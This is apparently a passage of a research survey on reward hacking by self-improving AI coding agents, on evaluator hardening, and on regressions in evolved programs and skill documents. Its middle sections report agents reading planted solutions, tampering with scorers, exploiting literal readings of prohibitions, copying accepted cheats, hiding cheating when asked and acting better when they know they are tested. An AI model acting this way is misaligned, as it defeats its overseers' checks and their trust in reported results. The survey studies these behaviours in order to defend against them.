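| SWE-bench Pro | Composer 2.5 | 74.7% | 54.0% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Opus 4.8 Max | 91.2% | 82.0% |
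| SWE-bench Multilingual | Composer 2.5 | 79.2% | 71.6% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | GPT-5.5 (highest effort) | 77.8% | 74.4% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Opus 4.6 Max | 76.3% | 76.1% |

Opus 4.8 Max passed 87.1% of SWE-bench Pro tasks, and 63% of those passes, or about 55% of all tasks, used a retrieved fix. Its score fell by only 14 points when it could no longer retrieve fixes, so it could probably have solved about three quarters of those tasks itself. Some of the drop may also come from losing access to ordinary documentation, which the restrictions block too.

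Restricting access also changed the ranking. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Composer 2.5 scored higher than GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.6 Max with standard access but lower than both with restricted access. The audit's results on SWE-bench Pro were unfavorable to Cursor, whose own model had the largest drop, though Cursor recommends benchmarks built from private code, such as its own.

These were single attempts at each task, but an improvement loop could make the problem worse. Robeyns and colleagues' agent rewrote itself partly to raise its score on SWE-bench tasks. If such an agent can reach old fixes, an edit that makes it better at finding them will pass the acceptance gate. Cursor also saw more hacking attempts when it told the model to work without stopping, as developers often do in unattended loops.

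Some tasks need internet access. In *CoEvoBench* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), agents have 24 hours to improve another agent's model and harness. They can use the internet, but the researchers block datasets that contain the benchmark's tasks. The researchers also hide the final test tasks. Agents can check their progress on a separate set of tasks, but they receive only scores.

After each run, an auditing agent reviews the file access, network logs and origin of the training data, and the researchers confirm any violation it reports. If the coding agent cheated, they score the original model instead of the trained one, using the submitted harness. This removes answers that the model learned in training, but it would not remove answers stored in the harness.

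### Instructions against hacking

Developers can only lock the channels they have thought of, so they often also tell agents not to cheat. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* tested whether this works when the instruction doesn't name the exploit. Each of its 89 tasks has a planted folder containing the reference solution and the tests. Five agents attempted every task under each of five instructions. The table shows how often they used the planted files.

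| Instruction | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.5% | 30.7% | 22.7% | 44.9% | 47.7% |
| Avoid an unspecified vulnerability | 15.9% | 17.4% | 11.8% | 25.0% | 59.8% |
| Avoid an information leak | 5.7% | 2.3% | 2.3% | 5.7% | 52.3% |
| Don't access solutions or tests | 0% | 1.1% | 0% | 3.4% | 7.0% |
| Don't read the planted folder | 0% | 0% | 0% | 4.5% | 16.3% |

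The second row, the general warning, is the most realistic because developers usually don't know which exploit an agent will find. The warning roughly halved the rate for four models. Gemini's rate rose by 12 points, but this could be chance because each condition had fewer than 90 runs. So a general warning is worth including, but it does not replace locking the evaluator.

Precise instructions worked better but could still be read literally. In one run, GLM-5.2 noted that the instruction prohibited reading the folder's files but not running them.

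The rates measured without any instruction may overstate bad intent. A note in the folder described its contents but did not forbid access, and in one run Claude Opus 5 told the user that it had read the tests and offered to start again without them. However, the benchmark misses every exploit its designers did not plant.

### Repairing an evaluator by attacking it

Developers can also look for unknown loopholes by having an agent attack the evaluator before the real run. Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, automated this with three roles:

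1. A hacker tries to pass the evaluator without solving the task. It may read the evaluator's code.
2. A fixer changes the evaluator so that it rejects the exploit.
3. A solver attempts the task honestly. If it fails, the system discards the fixer's change.

The cycle repeats until the hacker fails three times in one round or the task reaches its limit of ten rounds. Fixes to shared scoring code also spread to other tasks. The hacker and fixer used Gemini 3 Flash, and the researchers tested the repaired evaluators against the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro.

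| Benchmark | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| KernelBench | Attacks with a known exploit succeed | 62% | 0% |
| KernelBench | Attacks without hints succeed | 76% | 0% |
| Terminal Bench | Attacks with a known exploit succeed | 50% | 39% |
| Terminal Bench | Attacks without hints succeed | 39% | 17% |
| Terminal Bench | Honest attempts pass | 76% | 65% |

The KernelBench result depended on a correction made after the loop had ended. To save computing time, Zhong and colleagues used a fixed reference solution as the solver. That solution never used PyTorch's standard function for loading custom GPU code, so nothing stopped the fixer from blocking that function. The final evaluator rejected every honest kernel in the test. The researchers then had the fixer relax the evaluator. The relaxed version accepted 98% of Gemini's honest kernels and still blocked all attacks. But relaxing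 an earlier version in the same way raised the success rate of attacks without hints from 0% to 61%.

Terminal Bench was harder to repair because its tasks and exploits vary more. After the repairs, the attacker still succeeded on 30% of tasks with three attempts per task. An improvement loop may make hundreds of attempts. The repairs also narrowed what counts as a solution. In a task about debugging logistic regression, the repaired evaluator rejected legitimate programs that added regularization, a standard technique against overfitting.

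Some exploits required ideas that the hacker never had. Some tasks also can't be checked from the final state of the system. For example, one task asks the agent to overwrite a file several times before deleting it, but from inside the test environment the result looks the same as an ordinary deletion. Such a task needs a different test environment.

It is unclear how many benchmark tasks have such loopholes. Zhong and colleagues found exploits in 323 of 1,968 tasks, including 13 of the 89 in Terminal Bench 2.0. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) reports them in 409 of 1,860 tasks, including 47 of the 89 in Terminal Bench 2.0. Both papers report exactly 3,632 successful exploits, so they probably use the same runs but count the affected tasks differently.

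### Agents that write their own tests

In open-ended projects, the agent may write the tests as well as the program. Guo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents*, call the resulting problem the verifier–deployment gap, meaning the difference between the score from the agent's own tests and the program's performance on an evaluation the agent can't see. They had seven models write programs to play five Atari games. In each of ten rounds, the agent could rewrite both the program and its tests.

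All 35 final programs scored at least 0.70 out of 1 on their own tests, but 15 of them played worse than a program that chose random moves. Six of those 15 were Pong programs that scored −21, barely below the random score of −20.7. The hidden evaluation also changed how the games responded to actions, and the agents were not told. Part of the gap between test scores and actual play therefore comes from conditions that even carefully written tests might have missed.

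Stricter rules for the agent's tests did not close the gap. Guo and colleagues tried two rules separately. One allowed only changes that made the tests stricter, and the other required each program to beat a trivial one. In the game Breakout, each rule led to worse results than no rule for four of six models.

Guo and colleagues then added a hidden audit as the acceptance gate. If the current program scores b on the audit and the new one scores c, the gate accepts the new program when

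c ≥ b − max(δ_min, ρ|b|)

where δ_min and ρ set how large a loss the gate tolerates. The agent learns only whether the gate accepted its program. With this gate, the final Breakout score rose for all six models, from 7.9 to 30.0 in the case of Gemini 3 Flash.

This comparison did not control for how many programs each agent proposed. In a smaller comparison with equal numbers of proposals, the average score was 7.7 without a gate, 13.9 when the agent's own tests served as the gate, and 15.4 with the hidden audit. Most of the improvement therefore came from being able to keep the old program, and the hidden audit added relatively little. Revealing the audit's scores to the agents did not help any of the six models, and most did worse. But there were only three runs per condition, and the results varied widely.

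The tolerance keeps the gate from rejecting good programs because of noise, but small losses can add up. If the gate allows a 5% loss each time, ten such losses in a row leave only 60% of the original performance. The loop can also overfit to the audit, as *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) notes. In one of Guo and colleagues' runs, a program's audit score rose from 12.7 to 14.2 while its performance on the final evaluation fell from 17.6 to 13.8.

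### What accepted cheats teach other agents

When several agents share their work, one cheat that passes the evaluator may lead to more. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty visible test, so every correct program failed it. The instructions told agents not to write code just to pass particular tests, and to report tasks they could not complete.

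When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. When a shared record showed a teammate's cheat as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% when the record contained only honest work. Even without an example to copy, 30 of 68 agents cheated after reading that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, compared with 4 of 68 without that sentence.

Rejecting the cheat later gave only partial protection. A note that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw the rejected cheats still cheated. Vaid suggests that acceptance acts as permission and that the code also supplies a method. Deleting a rejected cheat from the record may work better than labeling it, because a labeled cheat still shows the method, but Vaid did not test this.

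Warnings from honest teammates worked best before the system had accepted the cheat. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated when the record did not label the cheat, compared with 82% when the record labeled it as accepted. Vaid therefore recommends that a system accept work only after it passes hidden tests.

Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were also more likely to cheat on a second problem in the same conversation (70%, versus 32% of those that had not). When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. Starting a new conversation for each task may therefore remove most of this effect.

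In networks of 256 agents with one planted cheater, cheating on one problem rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. The spread therefore depends heavily on the task, and it also depends on the model. Most experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna, while Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, found a similar spread in a different experiment. They trained small open models to bypass an evaluator, then gave the code those models wrote to other models as reference material. With ten reference programs, Claude Opus 4.7 used the bypass in 85% of its submissions, Claude Opus 5 in 17% and GPT-5.5 in 0.4%. In Vaid's experiments, the OpenAI models were the ones that copied cheats, so the two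 studies don't support a general ranking of developers.

Hu and colleagues also passed code along chains of agents. Across all tasks, honest solutions generally made cheating less common, but on hard tasks, where honest solutions were rare, cheating often continued after the original cheater had left. An improvement loop may be similarly vulnerable once easy improvements run out. In OpenEvolve, an accepted hack could influence many later candidates through the examples in the prompt, although neither study tested such a search.

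### How often the newest models cheat

The most recent comparison is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from Gray Swan, an AI security company, which reports how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It covers 20 models and averages the rates over 25 scenarios. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one scenario, an agent that had to free storage space deleted a file another team was still using.

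| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The figures for the Claude models, Grok and Gemini 3.8 Flash come from InternetUA's news report on the tracker, *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

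A low cheating rate on one test may not carry over to another. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* ran four of its models on two other benchmarks. All four cheated on at least 78% of the tasks in ImpossibleBench, where honest code can't pass, and on at most 2% in EvilGenie. In July, Constantin (2026) reported in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five models in a British government test of cybersecurity tasks had cheated, and that most did not admit it when asked.

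The newest models may also behave better because they recognize that they are being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment in which Claude Fable 5.2 took a planted shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt said that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. The same sentence lowered the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. In a task about making code faster, Fable 5.2 also exploited a weakness that nobody had planted. It moved work outside the part of the program that the evaluator measured and tuned the code to the evaluation data.

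## Evolved scheduling and placement programs: regressions outside the benchmark workloads

An evolved program can do worse than the one it replaced even if the agent that wrote it didn't cheat. Other groups now use the Berkeley systems tasks to compare search systems, and the evolved programs often beat human-written ones by a wide margin. For example, *Improving Coherence and Persistence in Agentic AI for System Optimization* (2026) introduced Engram, in which successive agents build on each other's code and notes. On a task called Prism, Engram beat the best human-written rule 27.94 to 21.89.

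These scores come from a fixed set of workloads. *AICHILLES* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces a tool, AIChilles, that searches for other valid workloads on which an evolved program does worse than the human-written original.

### The old program as the test

For most scheduling problems, nobody knows the best possible result on a large workload, so a low score may only mean that the workload is hard. AIChilles avoids this problem by running both programs on the same workload. If the original has solution quality q, runtime t and peak memory use m, and the evolved program has q′, t′ and m′, the four comparisons are:

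| Comparison | The evolved program has a weakness if |
|---|---|
| Correctness | it fails where the original succeeds |
| Runtime | t′ > F_t × t |
| Memory | m′ > F_m × m |
| Solution quality | q′ < q |

The user chooses the factors F_t and F_m, so the number of weaknesses depends partly on how much extra time and memory the user tolerates. Failures include crashes, timeouts and invalid results, according to the project's website, *AIChilles Risk Discovery*.

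The search has three stages:

1. A parser extracts the workload parameters from the evaluator's code, and a language model infers which values are valid. In Prism, for instance, every model must fit on one GPU. AIChilles then runs sample workloads on the original program and corrects the rules if it fails.
2. Four agents, one for each comparison, modify workloads to make the evolved program look worse. AIChilles counts how often each line of that program runs and favours workloads that produce a new pattern. Zhou and colleagues split the work because a single agent that had found one crash kept looking for similar ones.
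3. AIChilles groups the harmful workloads by the function that dominates the evolved program's execution. Each group counts as one distinct weakness.

A search on Prism cost about $9 in model fees and took 2.4 hours of processor time. Conventional testing tools with the same time budget found some crashes but did not detect a loss of solution quality on any task.

### Prism: placing models on GPUs

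Prism is a system for running many language models on a shared set of GPUs. Each GPU holds the weights of its models and uses the remaining memory for their KV cache, which stores intermediate results for the text they are processing. If this memory runs out, users wait longer. Xing, Qiao and colleagues, in *Automating Algorithm Discovery*, define the pressure on a GPU as

pressure = Σ (token rate × memory per token / latency target) / memory left for the cache

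where the sum covers all models on that GPU. The benchmark rewards a low pressure on the worst GPU. In Xing and colleagues' own run of OpenEvolve, the score combined this pressure with the rate of successful execution, but it had no term for runtime.

The human-written rule is 45 lines long. It sorts the models by demand and puts each one on the GPU with the lowest current pressure among those with room for it. With M models and G GPUs, this takes on the order of M×G steps.

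OpenEvolve's version has only 66 lines, but it calculates the pressure each GPU would have after adding the model and compares it with the pressure on every other GPU. For M models and G GPUs, the number of steps therefore grows on the order of M×G². Placing 100 models on 64 GPUs takes 409,600 steps instead of 6,400. If each step took a microsecond, placement would take 0.4 seconds instead of 6 milliseconds. With 8 GPUs, it would take 6.4 milliseconds instead of 0.8, a difference a developer could easily overlook.

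Engram's version has 456 lines. It tries several placement rules and model orders, then repairs each placement in up to 25 rounds. Each round tests possible swaps for every pair of GPUs. For each initial placement, 25 rounds visit 700 pairs with 8 GPUs (28 per round) and 50,400 pairs with 64 GPUs (2,016 per round).

Line count is therefore a poor guide to runtime. Cheng and colleagues recommend penalizing long code as a defense against stored answers. Such a penalty might have stopped Engram's version but probably not OpenEvolve's.

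### Better on one workload, worse on another

OpenEvolve's version also places models in a different order. It ranks them by demand multiplied by size, so large models tend to go first. The two invented workloads below show how this can help or hurt. Each uses two 80 GB GPUs, and the table gives the pressure on whichever GPU has more, so lower is better.

| Workload | Models (demand, size) | Human rule | OpenEvolve's version |
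|---|---|---|---|
| Very different sizes | (10, 10 GB), (3, 50 GB), (2, 20 GB) | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| Small models, one very busy | (8, 1 GB), (5, 3 GB), (4, 3 GB) | 0.12 | 0.16 |

In the first workload, the human rule puts the 20 GB model next to the 50 GB model because that GPU has the lower pressure at that moment. This leaves only 10 GB for the cache. The evolved version avoids the mistake by calculating what the pressure would be after placement.

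In the second workload, memory is plentiful and only demand matters. The human rule places the busiest model first and puts the other two together on the other GPU. The evolved version places the two larger models first, on separate GPUs, so the busiest model has to share a GPU with one of them.

The evolved version will score better on a benchmark with many workloads of the first kind, even though it is worse on the second kind. Zhou and colleagues similarly attribute the regressions they measured to assumptions the evolved program had picked up because they suited the benchmark, such as giving priority to large models.

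The paper also reports that Engram's version placed models worse on some workloads, because it accepts only changes that help immediately and can get stuck. However, the paper's later breakdown reports no losses in solution quality for Engram's programs, so the evidence on this point is inconsistent.

### 49 weaknesses in 30 programs

Zhou and colleagues tested 30 evolved programs. They came from three search systems (OpenEvolve, Engram and AdaEvolve, which shifts its effort towards the most productive lines of search), each used with GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6 on five tasks. AIChilles found 49 distinct weaknesses:

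| Type | Weaknesses |
|---|---|
| Runtime | 25 |
| Memory | 11 |
| Correctness | 7 |
| Solution quality | 6 |

The paper describes these figures as numbers of program instances, but they must be counts of weaknesses, because they add up to 49 and one program accounts for five of the runtime weaknesses. Fewer than 25 programs therefore had a runtime regression. All six Prism programs had at least one weakness of some kind, while at least one program for another task had none.

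The program with five runtime weaknesses also had four memory weaknesses. GPT-5 and AdaEvolve wrote it to schedule database transactions, which means choosing an order in which fewer transactions have to wait for the same data. The original program builds one schedule and considers a few random candidates for each position. The evolved program explores many partial schedules and stores every one it has evaluated. Storing every partial version of a single 500-transaction schedule takes 125,250 entries (1 + 2 + … + 500), compared with 500 for the schedule itself. The evolved program also limits the number of improvement attempts, but the count restarts after every success, so the limit does not bound the total runtime.

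An evolved program for placing experts on GPUs can crash when there are few experts. The original program adds extra copies one at a time, always copying the expert with the highest load per copy. Opus 4.6 and AdaEvolve sped this up by adding copies in batches of 20, each of a different expert from a list of the busiest. With 8 experts and 288 copies, the list has only 8 entries, and the program crashes when it tries to read a ninth.

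The same shortcut can also reduce solution quality. Suppose three experts have loads of 120, 30 and 20, with one copy each and two more copies to assign. The original gives both to the first expert, which lowers the highest load per copy to 40. Assigning the two copies as a batch gives one to each of the two busiest experts, which leaves the highest load per copy at 60.

### Penalising weaknesses during the search

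Zhou and colleagues then tried two ways to prevent these regressions in AdaEvolve with Opus 4.6. The first warned the model in the prompt about all four types of weakness. The second ran AIChilles for 100 iterations on each new candidate to search for weaknesses. If it found one, the candidate received a penalty of −100 and the model received the harmful workload as feedback. The table shows the change in benchmark score relative to the human-written program.

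| Task | Ordinary search | Warning in the prompt | AIChilles in the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction scheduling | +50% | +17% | +4% |
| Model placement (Prism) | +20% | +11% | 0% |
| Expert placement | +12% | +9% | +21% |
| Table reordering for SQL queries | +5% | +6% | +3% |
| Data transfer between clouds | −0.1% | −0.1% | −0.1% |

With the warning, AIChilles still found at least one weakness in the final program for every task, and the gains on Prism and transaction scheduling had already shrunk considerably. With AIChilles in the loop, it found no weaknesses in the final programs, but the Prism score fell to exactly that of the human program, and transaction scheduling kept only a small part of its gain.

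Expert placement is an exception because its gain grew. The harmful workloads may have helped the model find a better algorithm, but the paper gives only one score per condition, so the increase could also be chance variation between searches.

The final check used AIChilles, the same tool that had guided the search, so the programs may have overfitted to it. A different search method, or real workloads that the loop never used, would be a stronger check.

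The size of the penalty matters too. If the loop subtracted 100 from a transaction-scheduling score of 4,081, the program would still rank far above the human one, which scored 2,725. A hard condition would avoid this problem.

When Zhou and colleagues reported their findings to the AdaEvolve and Engram teams, the teams acknowledged that if an evaluator rewards only the benchmark score, a stronger search may exploit that score more aggressively and expose gaps in the evaluator. This explanation is reasonable because changing the evaluation removed the weaknesses that AIChilles could find. It also means that these systems achieved part of their published gains by making programs worse in ways nobody measured.

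### Whether the harmful workloads matter

Some of these workloads may never occur in practice. AIChilles checks whether a workload is valid, but not how common it is, and its instructions tell the agent to vary settings that are fixed in the original program, such as the number of GPUs. The crash with 8 experts and 288 copies requires an average of 36 copies per expert, which seems unlikely. A slightly worse placement on a workload that nobody runs is harmless, but a rare crash can still be serious if an outsider can trigger it deliberately.

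But regressions do occur on real workloads. In *Robustness Starts with the Objective*, Karimi, Bostandoost and colleagues (2026) evolved programs that decide which requests to admit to a GPU with limited capacity. They tested the programs on recorded requests from Microsoft's Azure cloud and compared them with a first-come, first-served rule.

A search for the best average result produced programs that turned down low-value requests to save room for better ones. This worked well on long streams of requests, but short streams often ended before the better requests arrived. The programs did worse than the simple rule on 7.5% of streams.

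Karimi and colleagues therefore changed what the search optimises. For each stream, they subtract the old program's cost from the new one's to get Δ, so a negative Δ is an improvement. They minimise the average of the worst 5% of these differences. This average accounts for the frequency and size of losses, and an extremely rare workload has little influence on it. If it is negative, the new program is also better on average across all streams, because the overall average can't be higher than the average over the worst ones.

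| What the search optimised | Average gain | Streams with a loss | Average result on the worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average difference | 29.8% | 7.5% | 9.2% loss |
| Average difference, with harder workloads added | 39.0% | 10.4% | 12.2% loss |
| Average of the worst 5% of differences | 12.3% | under 0.01% | 6.0% gain |

Adding difficult workloads did not help while the search still averaged over all workloads, because large gains on some offset the losses on others. *RAISE* (2026), which also adds difficult workloads, ranks programs by their average rather than their single worst case so that individual outliers don't dominate the search. Averaging the worst 5% is a compromise between the two.

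The robust programs gave up more than half of the average gain. If only the total over all streams matters, the first program in the table is better than the third, despite its losses. The third is better if a bad result harms a customer who doesn't benefit from gains on other streams.

Optimising for robustness doesn't always reduce the average gain. On two other tasks, packing virtual machines and choosing server locations, programs optimised for the worst 5% had average gains 14% and 66% larger than programs optimised for the average. *Robust Heuristic Algorithm Design with LLMs* (2025) reports much better worst-case results, better average results and no loss of speed when the model was shown inputs on which its program did badly. The lost gain on Prism may therefore be the result of one particular search rather than a necessary trade-off.

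### When a slower program is acceptable

A longer runtime can also be worth accepting for a better result. Cheng and colleagues studied transaction scheduling in two settings. In the first, the database had to schedule transactions as they arrived. They allowed only algorithms whose runtime grows in proportion to the number of transactions, and OpenEvolve rediscovered the best human-designed rule. In the second, the database could plan a whole batch in advance. They allowed runtime to grow with the square of the number of transactions, and OpenEvolve found a better algorithm. AIChilles could report this batch algorithm as a runtime regression, even though the algorithm meets the requirements of its setting.

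*Prism* (2025) describes a system that places an inactive model on a GPU as soon as new requests for it arrive, so a slow placement rule would add to the user's wait. The same rule might be acceptable for a cluster that an operator rearranges once a day.

### Setting limits in advance

Developers can decide before the search how much time and memory a program may use. Karimi and colleagues set the runtime limit at 5 milliseconds or 2.5 times the old program's median runtime, whichever was higher. The 5-millisecond minimum keeps the loop from rejecting a program that takes 3 milliseconds instead of 1, a difference that rarely matters. For a live system, the limit should also have an absolute maximum based on how long users can wait.

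A program can meet a runtime limit on the training workloads and exceed it on others. Karimi and colleagues enforced their limit only on the training workloads, and when they later tested programs for choosing server locations, most took longer than 5 milliseconds. To see how this can happen in the Prism example, suppose a program with M×G² growth is as fast as the human rule on 8 GPUs. It passes a limit of 2.5 times the old runtime there, but takes eight times as long as the human rule on 64 GPUs. The evaluator should therefore include the largest workload that the system must handle. It can also measure runtime at 8, 16, 32 and 64 GPUs with the same number of models. If the runtime roughly quadruples each time the number of GPUs doubles, it is growing with the square of that number.

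Memory needs a limit too, and the evaluator has to measure memory use independently. *Vulcan* (2025) describes an evolutionary search for rules that decide what to keep in a cache. The simulator relied on each program to report the memory it used for its own records. All fifty programs underreported this and exceeded their memory budget, so their apparent improvements of 3% to 5.1% came from an unfair comparison.

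Keeping the old program as a fallback after the search can prevent some regressions. Karimi and colleagues point out that a program that plans in advance can compare its solution with the old program's and return the better one. Prism could do this because it can calculate the pressure of a placement before moving any models. In the example with 100 models and 64 GPUs, running the human rule as well would add only 6,400 steps to 409,600. If the new search exceeded its time limit, the system could use the human rule's placement. A program that admits requests as they arrive can't compare complete solutions, because it has to commit to each decision before later requests arrive.

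## Acceptance rules for agent instructions: when the average rises and solved tasks break

An edit can also cause regressions on the benchmark's own tasks while raising the total score. Suppose category A makes up 70% of the tasks and category B the other 30%. An edit raises the pass rate in A from 50% to 60% and lowers it in B from 80% to 70%. The total rises from 59% (0.7 × 50 + 0.3 × 80) to 63% (0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 70), so a gate based only on the total accepts the edit. With the same gain in A, it would accept a loss of up to 23 points in B.

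This trade may be reasonable. If users bring the two kinds of task in the same proportions as the benchmark and every task matters equally, the edited version serves them better on average. But a developer whose customers depend on category B would probably have rejected the edit, and the total score doesn't show that a trade was made.

Category scores reveal this loss, but they can hide others. In category A, which has 100 tasks, the number solved rises from 35 to 42. The edit may have added seven solved tasks without breaking any, or it may have added 17 and broken 10. The gate has to compare the two versions task by task to tell these cases apart.

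### Edits to a skill document

*SkillOpt* (2026) applies such a gate to a skill document, a text file that tells an agent how to do a certain kind of task, including which steps to follow and how to use its tools. A language model proposes edits to the document, and the gate keeps an edit if it raises the total score on a set of validation tasks. Editing instructions poses the same acceptance problem as editing program code, because a new sentence that helps with some tasks can mislead the agent on others.

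*SAGE* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) keeps SkillOpt's method of proposing edits but replaces its gate. After each pass through the training tasks, SkillOpt already compares the old and new documents on the same tasks and shows the model which tasks broke, but its gate uses only the total.

The SAGE gate runs both documents on the same validation tasks. A task counts as a win if only the new document solves it and as a regression if only the old one does. Tasks with the same result under both documents don't count. With w wins, ℓ regressions and n tasks that the old document solved, the gate accepts an edit only if it meets three conditions:

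- **Discounted gain.** w − λℓ must be positive. The developer sets λ to 1 or more, so at λ = 2 each regression cancels two wins.
- **Cap on regressions.** ℓ/n must not exceed a limit τ.
- **Paired test.** The wins must outnumber the regressions by more than chance would easily explain.

At λ = 1, the paired test assumes that if the edit made no real difference, each changed task would be equally likely to be a win or a regression. The p-value is the probability of getting at least w wins in w + ℓ fair coin flips, and the gate requires it to be below a threshold α. Five wins and three regressions give 93/256, or about 0.36, which is weak evidence. Eight wins and no regressions give 1/256, or about 0.004. The ordinary gate accepts both edits.

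For a larger λ, the test uses a biased coin whose probability of a win is λ/(1 + λ), the share of wins among changed tasks at which wins and regressions balance. At λ = 2, it therefore checks whether significantly more than two thirds of the changed tasks are wins. With α at 0.05, an edit with no regressions needs five wins to pass at λ = 1, eight at λ = 2 and eleven at λ = 3.

The following table shows why the composition of a gain matters. The first two edits raise the total by the same amount.

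| Wins | Regressions | Net gain | Discounted gain at λ = 2 | p-value at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 8 | 8 | 0.004 |
| 20 | 12 | 8 | −4 | 0.11 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | −1 | 0.36 |

The paired test alone would not protect category B. Suppose the edit from the opening example broke no tasks in A and fixed none in B. With 100 tasks, it fixes seven and breaks three, and the test rejects it with a p-value of 0.17. With 1,000 tasks, it fixes 70 and breaks 30, and the p-value falls below 0.0001. The larger sample gives stronger evidence that the edit helps on balance, so the test accepts it even though category B still loses 10 points.

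The other two conditions can reject the edit if the developer sets them strictly enough. At λ = 3, the discounted gain is 70 − 3 × 30 = −20. A cap of 5% would also reject it, though narrowly, because the 30 regressions are 5.1% of the 590 tasks that the old document solved. Within category B, the edit broke 12.5% of the solved tasks, so a developer who cares about B should give it a separate cap. However, no test on validation tasks can detect the loss of a safeguard that those tasks never use.

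### The optimizer's curse

The paired test also addresses the optimizer's curse. When several candidates have noisy scores, the highest score tends to overestimate that candidate's true performance, even if each score is unbiased. This is the regressional form of Goodhart's law applied to a choice among candidates.

*Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps on Locally Served Reasoning* (2026) estimates the size of the effect. If none of k candidates is better than the original, the best one still appears to gain about

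(σ / √n) × √(2 ln k)

where n is the number of validation tasks and σ is the standard deviation of the change in score per task. In one search for better prompts, nine candidates, 100 tasks and a σ of 0.181 give 3.8 percentage points. The formula is too high for so few candidates. A simulation based on the actual task results gave a median of 2.6 points, and in one case out of 20 the illusory gain exceeded 4.6 points.

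Part of the noise comes from the agent itself. *DarwinX* (2026) notes that the same agent can get different results on the same tasks even at temperature zero, the setting meant to make a model's output repeatable. In *The Optimizer Is the Agent* (2026), an agent validated its best prompt again and got a score 4.2 points lower. The agent concluded that it should trust only consistent improvements of three to five points.

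Rerunning the winner doesn't reveal overfitting to reused validation tasks, a problem that *Does Your Generalist Skill Optimizer Really Incentivize Agentic Tasks?* (2026) lists alongside the optimizer's curse. SAGE doesn't solve this problem either, because Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their test controls the error for a single comparison, while the loop reuses the same validation tasks for many. If the test has a 5% chance of accepting a useless edit and the results are independent, the chance of accepting at least one of 20 useless edits is 64%.

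### SAGE on five benchmarks

Wang and colleagues compared the two gates on five benchmarks with four open models, giving both gates the same number of proposed edits. They define the regression rate as the share of already solved tasks that an accepted edit breaks. With DeepSeek-V4, this rate fell from 36.5% to 0% on LiveMath, a set of math problems, and from 42.8% to 0% on OfficeQA, which asks questions about U.S. Treasury Bulletins. The table averages the published results over the four models.

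| Benchmark | Regression rate, ordinary gate | Regression rate, SAGE | Gain in final score, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| OfficeQA | 41.5% | 0% | 12.8 |
| LiveMath | 34.8% | 0% | 15.4 |
| SpreadsheetBench | 17.4% | 0% | 2.6 |
| ALFWorld | 5.9% | 2.9% | 6.8 |
| SearchQA | 4.0% | 2.5% | 6.0 |

SAGE had the higher final score in all 20 combinations of model and benchmark, with an average gain of 8.7 points. Comparing tasks in pairs and penalising regressions added 6.2 points without the statistical test, and the test added the other 2.5.

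The researchers conclude that SAGE helps most where the ordinary gate causes the most regressions, but in their table only OfficeQA and LiveMath fit this pattern. On ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, there were few regressions to remove, yet scores rose by 1.6 to 11.5 points. On SpreadsheetBench, SAGE removed far more regressions, but scores rose less. With GLM-5.2 on SearchQA, the regression rate stayed at 2.4% while the score rose by 8.4 points. Preventing regressions therefore can't fully explain the gains. Each rejected edit also changes the document that later edits build on, so the searches under SAGE and the ordinary gate may have gone in different directions.

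Wang and colleagues don't report the size of the validation sets, the values of λ, α and τ, or how many edits each gate accepted. These figures matter because a gate that rejects every edit has a regression rate of zero. The final scores don't rule this out, because the paper compares them with SkillOpt's final scores, not the starting document's. If the ordinary gate made a document worse, rejecting every edit would also have looked like an improvement.

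The gate can accept few edits if the validation set is small. With 20 tasks, five wins and no regressions mean a gain of 25 points, which few single edits achieve. *Evolve Together, Fall into Place* (2026) had only 20 validation problems, and rerunning the same team of agents changed about a third of the outcomes. The researchers therefore set the significance threshold at 0.3. Their gate requires about two more solved problems than before to accept a new skill, but it reverts a change that a team has made to its own structure only if the team solves at least two fewer. With this much noise, many results fall between these limits, where the gate rejects new skills and keeps structural changes.

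### Noise in small categories

A developer who wants to protect each category faces the same shortage of data, because every category has fewer tasks than the whole benchmark. Suppose a category has 20 tasks and the agent solves each with a probability of 80%. The standard error of its pass rate is

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 20) ≈ 0.09

or about 9 percentage points. A fall of 5 points is a single task and may well be noise. The difference between two such runs is noisier still, with a standard error of nearly 13 points.

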